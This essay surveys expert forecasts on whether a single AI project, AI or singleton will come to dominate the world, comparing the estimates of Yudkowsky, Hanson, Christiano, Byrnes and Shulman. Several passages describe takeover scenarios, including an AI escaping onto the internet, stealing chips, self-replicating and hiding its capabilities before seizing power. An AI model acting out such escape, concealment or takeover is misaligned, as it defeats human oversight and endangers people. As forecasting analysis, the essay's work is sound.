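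On 15 August 2023, Yudkowsky debated this kind of cooperation with the programmer George Hotz, who described their disagreement in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). They discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both are better off if neither does than if both do. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences could cooperate even if they played only once. Hotz thought they would betray each other, and expected AIs to remain inscrutable masses of numbers instead of becoming more like formal systems. This is a serious objection for present AIs, because nobody can tell from billions of parameters whether an AI will keep a promise. It is less convincing for superintelligences, which might redesign themselves so that others could trust them.

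If Yudkowsky is right about bargaining, a singleton is more likely than one AI outgrowing everyone else, because a firm enough agreement among all the powerful AIs would also count as a singleton. He gave no figure for the probability of a singleton either. The number of AIs still mattered to him in one respect, because if one in a million cooperating AIs cared about humans, humans might get a millionth of the universe, which is a great deal.

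His later work is consistent with this. In 2025 he published a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about an AI takeover. According to Scott Aaronson's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI copies itself all over the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology. Aaronson, a computer scientist, suspected that the story left out practical bottlenecks. The story features a single AI, but this is weak evidence of how probable Yudkowsky considers a single winner, because a story has to pick one scenario. The policy he favors does not depend on that probability. According to the debate summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he wants a treaty that bans *anyone* from building superintelligence. His opponent in the debate, Mark Miller, feared that such a pause would itself make a singleton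 more likely.

### Byrnes's defense of the local view

By 2025, few AI safety researchers still expected a small group to build a world-dominating AI with little warning. Steven Byrnes defended that expectation in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He quotes Paul Christiano's recollection that Yudkowsky thought superintelligence "would likely emerge from a small group rather than a large industry". This account is second-hand, but its "likely" is closer to a probability of a local takeoff than the one in Yudkowsky's own list.

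Byrnes doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different and much more powerful learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and its design is simple enough to fit in the human genome. The same design can learn to farm, run a company or control a robot without anyone redesigning it.

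From this, Byrnes derives a sharper takeoff than most forecasters expect:

- Training a human-level AI might take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, puts the same step at millions of person-years.
- The step would last two years at most, and possibly less than a week, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone had put the new kind of AI to use.

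This account does not require recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will already be excellent at everything else.

He finds it hard to see how the world could then avoid an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Even if weaker AIs of the new kind arrived first and spread widely, he thinks a later one could crush or outbid them, unless progress was far more gradual than he considers plausible. But he says an AI with that advantage might not become a permanent singleton. It might secure the world's data centers against dangerous rivals and then delete itself. Byrnes's "central expectation" is that a superintelligence will escape onto the internet in a world much like today's, but he gives no percentage.

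Byrnes's account has a difficulty that Yudkowsky's did not, because Yudkowsky's winner has a private insight, while Byrnes thinks researchers are publishing their progress toward the new algorithm. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and he expects a training run to take only a couple of weeks. A group that read the right paper might therefore be only weeks behind the leader. Byrnes answers that the first AI to steal some chips could use them to steal more, but this works only if a lead of a few weeks is enough.

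Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found such a valuable algorithm. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for many years despite a million-dollar prize. He is right that an important idea can take a very long time to find. But he also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and that now looks much less plausible.

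### Three, ten and twenty percent

The most detailed response came from a commenter on Byrnes's essay, almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In one comment, the commenter links to an essay by Greenblatt as their own work.

Greenblatt's main objection was that a weak version of the new algorithm would come before the strong one. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters of chips. Somebody with far more hardware would therefore have a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had compared his scenario to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and went from skilled to superhuman with little extra work by its designers. Greenblatt replied that this step probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and that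 programs had taken years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go.

The comments give three probabilities:

- **3 percent:** a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. This assumes that other developers are not deliberately holding back. Greenblatt might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree.
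- **10 percent:** a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research.
- **20 percent:** a jump of that size happens at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence.

Greenblatt also thought the enormous investment in AI was about two-to-one evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because such investment would be expected if takeoff were gradual but not if it were sudden. Someone who had been 90 percent sure of a sudden takeoff should then drop to about 82 percent.

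The 10 and 20 percent are estimates of the chance of a sudden jump, not of a single winner, so a jump would count even if three companies made it in the same month. The 3 percent is much closer to what Yudkowsky described in 2008, but it excludes the case where a large company pulls ahead of everyone with an enormous data center.

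## Why did Robin Hanson put it at one percent or less?

Robin Hanson gave such a low figure because he was estimating the chance of a specific event, in which one tiny AI project suddenly overtakes the rest of the world, including every other AI project. He thought that progress comes in many small pieces from many places, so a small team would almost never get that far ahead. His figure doesn't cover a large company or government pulling ahead, and it is not a probability of a singleton.

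### Four versions of the number

Four versions of Hanson's figure are in circulation, each for a different event.

| Date | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A single hand-coded AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful | Less than 1% |
| Undated | A very small group builds an AI that grows very quickly from a millionth of the world economy, or less, to much more than the rest of it | About 1% |
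| 2023, podcast | Yudkowsky is completely right, and AI kills everyone in the near future | Less than 1% |
| 2023, essay | An AI finds a far faster way to improve itself at almost everything, becomes an agent, and changes its goals radically without its owners noticing | Much less than 1% |

Hanson gave the 2008 figure himself on 18 November, early in the exchange of posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, and called it his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky. His impression was that Yudkowsky put the probability of the same event above 10 percent. "Hand-coded" excludes emulations, which are human minds copied onto computers. Hanson thought emulations would probably come first.

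The figure is undated and second-hand, from an online comment about Hanson's views. According to the same comment, he put the risk of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI between 1 and 50 percent. Other commenters have guessed that he gives a foom a probability of 5 percent or more.

The podcast figure comes from Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 transcript. When the host asked whether the probability was also below 0.1 percent, Hanson said he was even more confident that it was too early to work on the problem, but he didn't give a lower number.

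In the 2023 essay, Hanson argued that the scenario combines too many unlikely assumptions. Very large jumps in a technology are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. He thought all three together would be rarer still. One reader objected that the first two are closely related, since an AI that could improve itself in general would probably also make a large jump. If each of the three had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1 percent, but if the first two always came together, it would be 1 percent.

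The essay's figure is lower than the one from 2008, but it is for a narrower event, so the difference doesn't show that Hanson had become more confident. The essay adds conditions about the AI's goals and its owners' attention. An AI project that took over the world and stayed loyal to its owners would count under the 2008 version but not under the essay's.

Hanson's low estimate did not come from doubts about AI itself. In 2008 he thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. In a 2013 post, an Econlib writer agreed with him that a superintelligence would come gradually and from many places, but was surprised that he took superintelligence so seriously.

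### Progress in small pieces

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if much of it comes in a few big jumps. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave two kinds of evidence that progress is usually not very lumpy. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is about the same in every academic field. The performance of the best locomotives has also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought computing had been producing lumps like it for 70 years.

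He explained this pattern to Hanania with an idea from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Knowledge ranges from abstract to specific, and most useful knowledge is specific. Somebody who runs a coal plant needs some thermodynamics, but mostly needs to know about that plant, its pipes and its staff. So an AI with a brilliant general insight would still have a lot to learn, and it could learn much of this only by trying things out in the world, which is slow.

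In a satirical post from 2011, Hanson imagined somebody who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to get better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon rules the world. His point was that "intelligence" may be like "betterness", a name for many separate abilities that nobody can improve all at once. Later that month he compared a mind to New York, which is great because of thousands of small things. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a function. He guessed that people needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence.

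Hanson's favorite test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was far ahead of everyone else in a technology that seemed ideal for self-improvement. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough without thousands of small ones. Unlike Engelbart's team, however, an AI might be able to redesign its own mind.

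The evidence from citations and locomotives is also weaker than it looks. It shows that a typical innovation is small, but a foom would be one of the most extreme innovations ever. Estimating how often those happen requires looking at the largest cases.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes how earlier eras of growth gave way suddenly to new ones in which growth was 60 to 250 times as fast. The three transitions he names are the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more widely each time. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbors copying them and having children with them. Industry began in a few places, but those places needed trade with others, and others could copy them. Hanson thinks the gains spread more widely mainly because information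 leaks more easily than it used to.

This history alone does not justify an estimate near one percent. One of the three transitions was close to a complete takeover. The trend toward sharing makes another one less likely, but three cases are too few to show that the chance has fallen from one in three to one in a hundred. Most of the reduction has to come from the other conditions, that the winner starts out tiny and wins suddenly.

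Hanson was not very confident that the historical pattern would hold. In November 2008 he gave a probability of one quarter to one half that the series of growth eras would *not* continue roughly as before. His figure of less than 1 percent therefore implies that he thought a foom very unlikely even if the pattern broke. The chance of a foom given a break must have been below 4 percent if he gave a break 25 percent, or below 2 percent if he gave it 50 percent.

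### Beating everyone at once

Hanson gave his most precise definition of a foom in a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias: within hours to months, a small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, or at stealing resources while protecting their own. The rest of the world includes all the other AI teams and their AIs. So a foom does not follow from AI being far smarter than people, or from a world full of AIs growing very quickly.

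In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead of its competitors. A lead tends to be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if competitors need each other's products, share technical standards or can find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into further improvement. He thought that this speed and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

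Hanson also used companies to make his case. He told Hanania that any ordinary company is a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than one person, and that companies improve themselves, but slowly. Many hedge funds already use AI to trade, so a fund gets no great advantage just from using it. To take over the market, a fund's AI would have to be much better than everyone else's.

In their 2011 debate, Yudkowsky raised the argument that whoever could run emulations 10 percent faster would soon control the entire market for them. Hanson replied that a small advantage in one respect rarely lets a company take over everything. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which are inefficient. He had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the least productive ones still took ten years to go out of business.

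That is good evidence that a lead in ordinary business turns into dominance only slowly. A company with an efficient factory has to build more factories and hire more workers before it can replace its rivals. The evidence is less relevant to an AI that can copy itself onto any computer it buys or steals.

### Twenty doublings or sixty

In December 2008, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, "or sixty doublings", which means one doubling every 2.8 hours. (Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66 doublings.) He reasoned that an AI that could take over the world must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, because there are roughly ten billion people, and that it would start out far less capable than one person.

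Yudkowsky disputed this description. He expected it to take years to get an AI to the critical point, and he expected far less growth between that point and nanotechnology than Hanson had described. Hanson was measuring the total capacity to get things done, which he compared to economic output, while Yudkowsky was measuring the quality of thinking. Yudkowsky estimated that correcting obvious human failings, such as clinging to silly ideas, would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. An AI that took over by theft or trickery would not have to produce as much as ten billion people, so Hanson's sixty doublings are probably too many.

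The second-hand version of his estimate requires only a third as many. A project that starts at a millionth of the world economy has to double about twenty times to match it, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. If this takes three months, the project doubles every four and a half days. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so the project would have to grow roughly 1,200 times as fast, far more than the 60- to 250-fold increases in growth rate during past transitions.

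However, the project could get there at one of those past rates if it had more time. A doubling time 60 to 250 times shorter than today's would be between 22 days and three months. If one project grew at that rate while the rest of the world went on as before, its twenty doublings would take between 14 months and five years. Hanson expects the *world* economy to start growing about that fast one day. So his low figure depends more on his belief that nobody could keep the faster growth to themselves than on a limit to the speed of growth.

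### The vote at Jane Street

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The proposition was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon "dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson gave this wording from memory at the start of the debate. In a post four days later, he wrote "much larger" instead of "larger".

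Before the debate, 45 people voted for the proposition, which was Yudkowsky's side, and 40 voted against it. Afterwards, 32 were for and 33 against. Hanson counted this as a win, though his side had lost seven votes and led only because Yudkowsky's had lost thirteen. The moderator called the count highly unscientific. Hanson thought people could probably learn little about him from the result, because those arguing for unusual views tend to win such debates.

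A 45 to 40 vote doesn't mean that the audience gave the proposition a 53 percent chance, because somebody who was 51 percent sure voted the same way as somebody who was 99 percent sure. The proposition was also much weaker than the claim that a singleton will emerge. If the first farmers ended up with half of the farming world, several AI companies that together ended up with two thirds of the future world would make the proposition true. A person could vote for it and still agree with Hanson that the chance of a foom is less than one percent.

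### At least a century

In the 2019 interview, Hanson said he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this on how much progress experienced AI researchers saw in their own areas. He distrusted their direct forecasts, which often put it 40 or 50 years away. When researchers were asked in surveys when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as far away. Hanson thought the two answers should nearly agree, because employers would use computers for any job they could do more cheaply than people.

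To show how a timeline affects near-term risk, Hanson imagined that AI was expected to take 200 years. If it depended on one enormous breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving would be half a percent each year, or about 22 percent over 50 years. If progress came in many small steps, AI would take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10 percent, and the chance of it arriving in the next 50 would be close to zero. So Hanson needed both a long timeline and smooth progress to rule out an early surprise.

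The timeline matters most for his podcast answer, because the question was about the near future. The 2008 figure has no deadline, so a later arrival of AI would not lower it.

In 2023 Hanson said that ChatGPT was "just not close" to doing most of what a human mind can do, and he expected a similar wave of excitement in another 30 years. After the progress since then, his timeline of a century looks much too long. This weakens his answer on the podcast and is some reason to trust his judgment of AI less. But he could be badly wrong about when AI arrives and still be right that its gains will spread, especially if several companies are making the rapid progress.

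*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an online rebuttal, quotes a later post in which Hanson restated his forecast. If past trends continue, he expects the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and then to double every few months or faster. A decade-long transition would give competitors much more time to copy the leader than a foom of hours to months.

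### The debate with Shapira

In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI is very likely to be catastrophic. Hanson still thought AGI could take a hundred years. He mainly extrapolated the trend in how much human work machines had taken over, while Shapira looked at how many kinds of task AI could do and how well it did them. Shapira's measure is better for predicting a sudden takeover, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, and an AI trying to take over would not have to wait for them.

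They also disagreed about what makes economies grow. Hanson said growth comes from finding innovations and spreading them, and that the spreading matters more. In his written analysis of the debate, Shapira answered that an innovation could spread from one part of a giant AI to another in less than a millisecond. If slow spreading holds growth back, a single AI could escape that limit, even on Hanson's theory.

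This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because it suggests why growth might now be faster inside one project than across the world. But rival AIs could spread innovations internally just as quickly, so the leader would still have to find more innovations than all its rivals combined, or keep its own from leaking.

Hanson had also said that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow faster than the whole. Shapira pointed out that apes were part of the world too, and humans left them behind. Hanson had already explained this in 2011, saying that chimpanzees could neither copy what humans did nor contribute enough to gain from it. They therefore disagree partly about whether the leader's rivals would be more like chimpanzees or more like the neighbors of the first farmers. Other companies with their own AIs would be much more like the neighbors, though people without AIs might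 be more like the chimpanzees.

### What deep learning changed

In 2011 Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and only slightly to better general designs. He was sympathetic to Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts, though he conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky expected that an AI with the right design would absorb what it needed from the internet.

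Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, has turned out to be much closer to Yudkowsky's picture in this respect. Language models learned what they know from enormous amounts of text through a general method, rather than having it typed in, and they did far better than systems built by hand. In the 2019 interview, Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his view of intelligence if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system. Deep learning is a good candidate, since it improved image recognition, translation and game playing within a few years.

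But the method needed huge amounts of content and computing power, as Hanson had expected. He had also said in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods at a larger scale, which describes the rise of deep learning fairly well. The breakthrough was lumpy but not local, because laboratories all over the world adopted it. It counts against Hanson's view of how minds work, but it supports his belief that a small team with a clever design would not leave everyone else behind.

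It also made his figure less relevant to the present. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a project with a millionth of that would have about $100 million a year to spend. Leading AI companies spend far more. If the rest of the world stood still, a company that controlled a thousandth of the world economy would have to double ten times to match it, rather than the twenty needed from a millionth. A country with a quarter of world output would only have to triple, which takes fewer than two doublings.

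A large company or a state would still have to keep its discoveries from leaking and beat all its rivals combined, so Hanson's arguments apply to it too. But they are much weaker in this case, because they rely heavily on the winner starting out tiny. Someone could accept his one percent for a very small group and, without contradiction, give a far higher probability to a large company or a state.

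## What chance of one dominant project did Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman leave?

Paul Christiano put a 10 to 20 percent chance on the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined, and a similar chance on a singleton that stops economic growth before AI has sped it up much. He gave no overall probability of a singleton. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI since the 2000s, gave no number for one dominant project, state or coalition of AIs, but he described two ways one could arise.

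Christiano and Shulman argued with Yudkowsky in written conversations in the autumn of 2021. They agreed with him that AI would become enormously powerful and would speed up its own development. But they expected it to improve continuously, with plenty of weaker systems in use before the strongest ones arrived.

### Christiano's figures

Christiano gave his numbers in a comment under one of these conversations, which was posted on 23 February 2022. Another commenter had asked how he could be so confident that progress would be smooth. He replied with the probabilities below and wondered whether they counted as confident.

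| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four years | About 30% |
| The "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines | Maybe 10–20% |
| No singularity at all | Similar to 10–20% |
| Rapid economic growth with only moderate automation of thinking | Similar to 10–20% |
| A singleton that halts growth before output doubles in four years | Similar to 10–20% |

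The last three are only examples. Christiano was arguing that anyone who takes many strange futures seriously has to give each a fairly low probability. He probably didn't think hard about the singleton figure in particular.

That figure also leaves out most of the singletons that Bostrom's definition allows, such as a world federation that forms after decades of AI-driven growth, or an AI that takes over and covers the Earth with factories. It counts only a government or an AI that gains control early and then holds the economy back, perhaps by forbidding further AI development. Every case it counts is a singleton, so Christiano must have thought the chance of a singleton of any kind was at least about 10 to 20 percent, and it could have been much higher.

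Adding the figures does not give a better estimate. Yudkowsky's world is presumably one kind of fast takeoff, so adding its 10 to 20 percent to the 30 percent would count that world twice. Adding the same 10 to 20 percent to the figure for the early singleton gives 20 to 40 percent, but this leaves out every singleton that forms after a gradual takeoff. The total may also include worlds in which several AIs advance quickly together but never unite.

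It isn't entirely clear what Christiano meant by Yudkowsky's world, because Yudkowsky's own expectations had changed. When asked in November 2021 whether a few people with $1 million to $10 million a year might overtake several laboratories that each spend more than $1 billion, Yudkowsky said this was still possible in principle but no longer what he mainly expected. Christiano's 10 to 20 percent may therefore include a sudden jump at a large company, which Hanson's one percent for a tiny project does not.

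Christiano gave a fast takeoff 30 percent, but he may have given a slow one only 30 to 50 percent. World output never doubles within a year if there is no singularity, or if a singleton halts growth early. If he meant these as separate possibilities, they account for the other 20 to 40 percent. The estimate for a slow takeoff is therefore an inference, and a shaky one. In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which is close to the 30 percent in his own comment.

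### What the growth test measures

Christiano had proposed his test four years earlier, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so it grows by slightly less than 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. If growth in successive years is 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 100 percent, output rises 2.4-fold in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 3, 5, 10 and then 100 percent, output rises by only 23 percent before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast.

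Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise economic growth to 50 percent a year, and he thought getting from there to 100 percent would take years, not months. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect. He thought this reasoning had a great record for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

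This matters for dominance because the value of a lead depends on what everyone else has. Christiano thought that an AI at roughly the level of a chimpanzee, but designed to be useful, would "almost certainly be enough to get a decisive strategic advantage" in the world of 2018. But he expected that by the time anybody had one, the rest of the world would have many systems nearly as good.

Christiano first wrote that he had set the test's threshold so that no plausible historical precedent would pass it. But Kokotajlo had checked estimates of world output going back thousands of years for any period in which output doubled without having doubled over some earlier period four times as long. He found two, both around the time of the agricultural revolution. The 300 years after 1300 were almost a third, but output had also doubled at one point in the long period before that and then declined.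 Christiano conceded the mistake. He suspected that better data would make the old accelerations look smoother, which is plausible, because most of the early figures are population estimates multiplied by an assumed constant income per person. He now described a fast takeoff as something like the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

A more serious problem is that powerful AI may not show up in the economic figures. Yudkowsky thought that regulators might keep useful AI off the market for years, and that an AI planning to seize power might hide how capable it was. In either case, economic output could stay nearly flat until the end, even if the AI itself had improved smoothly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that economic growth is an overrated measure of takeoff. People could lose control of events well before any unusual growth.

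Finally, the test measures only total world output, regardless of who produces it. Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world doesn't grow at all. World output then rises almost fivefold in four years but never doubles in a single year. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, even though the country's share of world output rises from 25 to 84 percent.

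The 30 percent is therefore an estimate of how suddenly growth will arrive, not of how many actors will share it. Astral Codex Ten links the two by arguing that whoever has the first AI in a fast takeoff will have complete control, whereas a slow takeoff leaves the outcome to ordinary political and economic competition. That link is reasonable as a tendency, but several companies could share a fast takeoff, and one state could become dominant in a slow one.

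### Why crowded fields rarely have one runaway winner

Christiano doubted a sudden leap mainly for economic reasons. If something is obviously valuable, he argued, many people will work on it and try many different approaches. In fields with a lot of spending, most technological progress is gradual by almost any measure. He had seen no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, whereas he thought somebody could have made an excellent argument in advance that nuclear weapons would be one.

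The commenter who had questioned his confidence objected that the prediction depends on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their airplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but the field of flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group invented an unknown "Technology X" and used it to build superhuman AI, a defender of Christiano's theory could always say afterwards that Technology X had been an uncrowded field.

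Christiano answered that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first. In a small field nobody pays attention to it until it pulls ahead, but in a big field people notice earlier and invest heavily while it is still behind, as they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. Both technologies then improve smoothly, so an observer can see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. Christiano allowed that a private project could still surprise outsiders by working in secret, for example by putting in 20 person-years before announcing anything, but he thought such surprises were getting smaller relative to the field.

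This is a good answer if the new technology needs years of development, but the commenter doubted that a dangerous AI would. Much of the work of turning an idea into a product goes into making it convenient for customers and compatible with their other software, and an AI could seize power without either. The commenter also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect reversed. Perhaps many people work in a field because it offers many small improvements that an ordinary researcher can find. If so, the large number of people working in AI would show that it currently advances in small steps, but wouldn't rule out a rare big discovery later.

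Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden leap was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their lines split about seven million years ago, a short time next to the 500 million years in which animals had been getting smarter. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year. He replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large improvement could stay within easy reach, unused, for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find such an improvement early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the CEO remembers, sales jump from nearly nothing to millions, but a company that cares about profit would not have forgotten.

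Yudkowsky responded that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It had selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for physics and metallurgy. This weakens Christiano's reply without refuting it. Developers improve the abilities they can measure or sell, and an important ability might not be among them. But thousands of people testing AI systems on a huge range of tasks would probably find it much sooner than evolution did.

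### A small test of the argument

In late 2021, researchers outside the big laboratories published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, because an unknown group seemed to have overtaken a leading laboratory by a huge margin.

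But MuZero had reached a higher score with all that training, so the ratio of 2,000 to 1 exaggerated the improvement. An outside estimate put it at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that DeepMind hadn't cared much about learning from few frames, and that there had been improvements of about fourfold and twofold in the two years before. DeepMind then published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky agreed that the episode counted in Christiano's favor. He added that even jerky progress will look smooth most of the time, so Christiano should expect to win most such arguments and lose a big one every year or two.

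Both of them were right that one ordinary result in Atari games is very little evidence about whether AI will ever make a big jump. But it illustrates how an apparent leap by outsiders can turn out to be a modest gain on a measure that the large laboratories had neglected.

### Large laboratories

In another comment from 2022, Christiano said he expected the most powerful AI to come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought new ideas might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. He also expected that laboratories would be able to share the improvements that AIs made to AI, just as they share research now. By the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to be producing about $1 trillion a year in other parts of the economy.

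He added that growth models and existing trends implied a reasonable probability of a fast takeoff by his test, but a "very low probability" of one that takes only weeks or comes from a small team. This seems to conflict with the 10 to 20 percent he gave Yudkowsky's world. Most likely, the very low probability was what his models implied, and the 10 to 20 percent allowed for the models being wrong. He may also have had different events in mind, since Yudkowsky's world need not involve a small team.

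These predictions show the limits of Christiano's argument from crowded fields. If a great idea cuts the computing power needed by at most a factor of ten, a small team with a thousandth of the leader's budget will still be far behind. But a company that already has the largest computers could get the same idea and end up well ahead of everybody. AI has many researchers and a lot of money, yet only a few organizations can afford the biggest systems. Christiano's argument is strong evidence against a runaway winner when thousands of projects compete, but it is weaker when there are only three or four, because luck, better management or a government's support may not average out across so few, and one project could pull ahead.

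### Christiano's figures for AI takeover

In 2023 Christiano published a longer set of probabilities, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces and turns into diagrams. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. This consists of 15 percent for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 percent for one by the smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. That total is made up as follows:

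- 22 percent for AI takeover.
- 9 percent for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war.
- 15 percent for ruining the future some other way, for example by "creating a permanent dystopia", by driving ourselves crazy or by making unwise commitments.

None of these is the probability of a singleton. The AIs in a takeover might remain rivals, so some of the 22 percent may not involve a singleton. A permanent world dictatorship under human rulers would be a singleton, but it belongs in the last group with disasters that leave nobody in charge. A world government that turned out well would be in the 54 percent of futures that humanity does not ruin.

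A commenter on the diagrams pointed out a case that doesn't fit well anywhere on them. AI might keep a single immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which the world recovers. The dictator would meet Bostrom's definition while the regime lasted, but the future would not be irreversibly ruined.

Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely. He said they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent the next. He put the chance of a takeover by AIs built by humans at 15 percent, but thought it would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it. The figures therefore depend heavily on how people respond, and an effective response could involve a good deal of central control.

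### Shulman's "separate, additional miracle"

Shulman was at least as skeptical as Christiano of a sudden leap by one group. In the 2021 conversations, his default model was that AIs improve both AI software and the chips it runs on. Each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates wildly towards the end. He pointed out that this doesn't require a secret algorithm. He thought that also expecting AGI to arrive through an enormous jump in performance, with no worse versions before it, meant adding a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same moment, which "takes a big probability penalty".

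His evidence was that thousands or millions of people had explored a vast range of technologies, including computer science, and had found so few ideas that produced a huge jump that the many small advances mostly averaged out. AIs were also overtaking people in one area after another over decades, while still using far less computing power than a human brain. Some jumps do happen, as in 2012, when researchers ran a neural network called AlexNet on graphics chips and greatly improved image recognition. Shulman thought AI was more likely than usual to pass any given milestone during such a jump, but that it would still pass most milestones without one.

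Yudkowsky was unimpressed by evidence from other technologies. He imagined somebody at the dawn of humanity measuring how high various animals fly to judge how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster in the conversation, replied that nobody was using the data to predict how much mature AI would change the world. The data showed how often one clever innovation greatly improves something many people already spend heavily to improve. Her reply is fair, since Shulman also expected AI to far surpass earlier technologies. He was asking whether one group would do it alone, and early humans had no industry of well-funded competitors working on the same problem.

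"Big" is too vague to turn into a number, so this is at best a near-explicit estimate, and it covers only the sudden leap. According to Cotra, Shulman gave a higher probability of doom than Christiano did, so the estimate doesn't imply that he was relaxed about AI.

### Copies that act as one

In earlier writing, Shulman described how one actor could become very large without a sudden discovery. He wrote two essays on brain emulations for the 2008 debate that Hanson and colleagues later collected, and developed the subject in a 2010 paper on "superorganisms".

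Once the owner of an emulation (a human mind copied onto a computer) has trained it for a job, each further copy costs only the hardware to run it. The copies start with the same memories and values, so they may care more about their shared goals than about their own survival. Competition would favor groups with this attitude, because they could delete outdated copies and replace them with better-trained ones without resistance. The result would be a superorganism, a group of emulations that sacrifice themselves for the whole as worker ants do for their colony.

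As Bostrom also argued, such a group could grow larger than any human organization, because its members would not have conflicting interests. Shulman saw a danger that superorganisms would override human values, but thought they could also make it easier to solve global problems that require cooperation.

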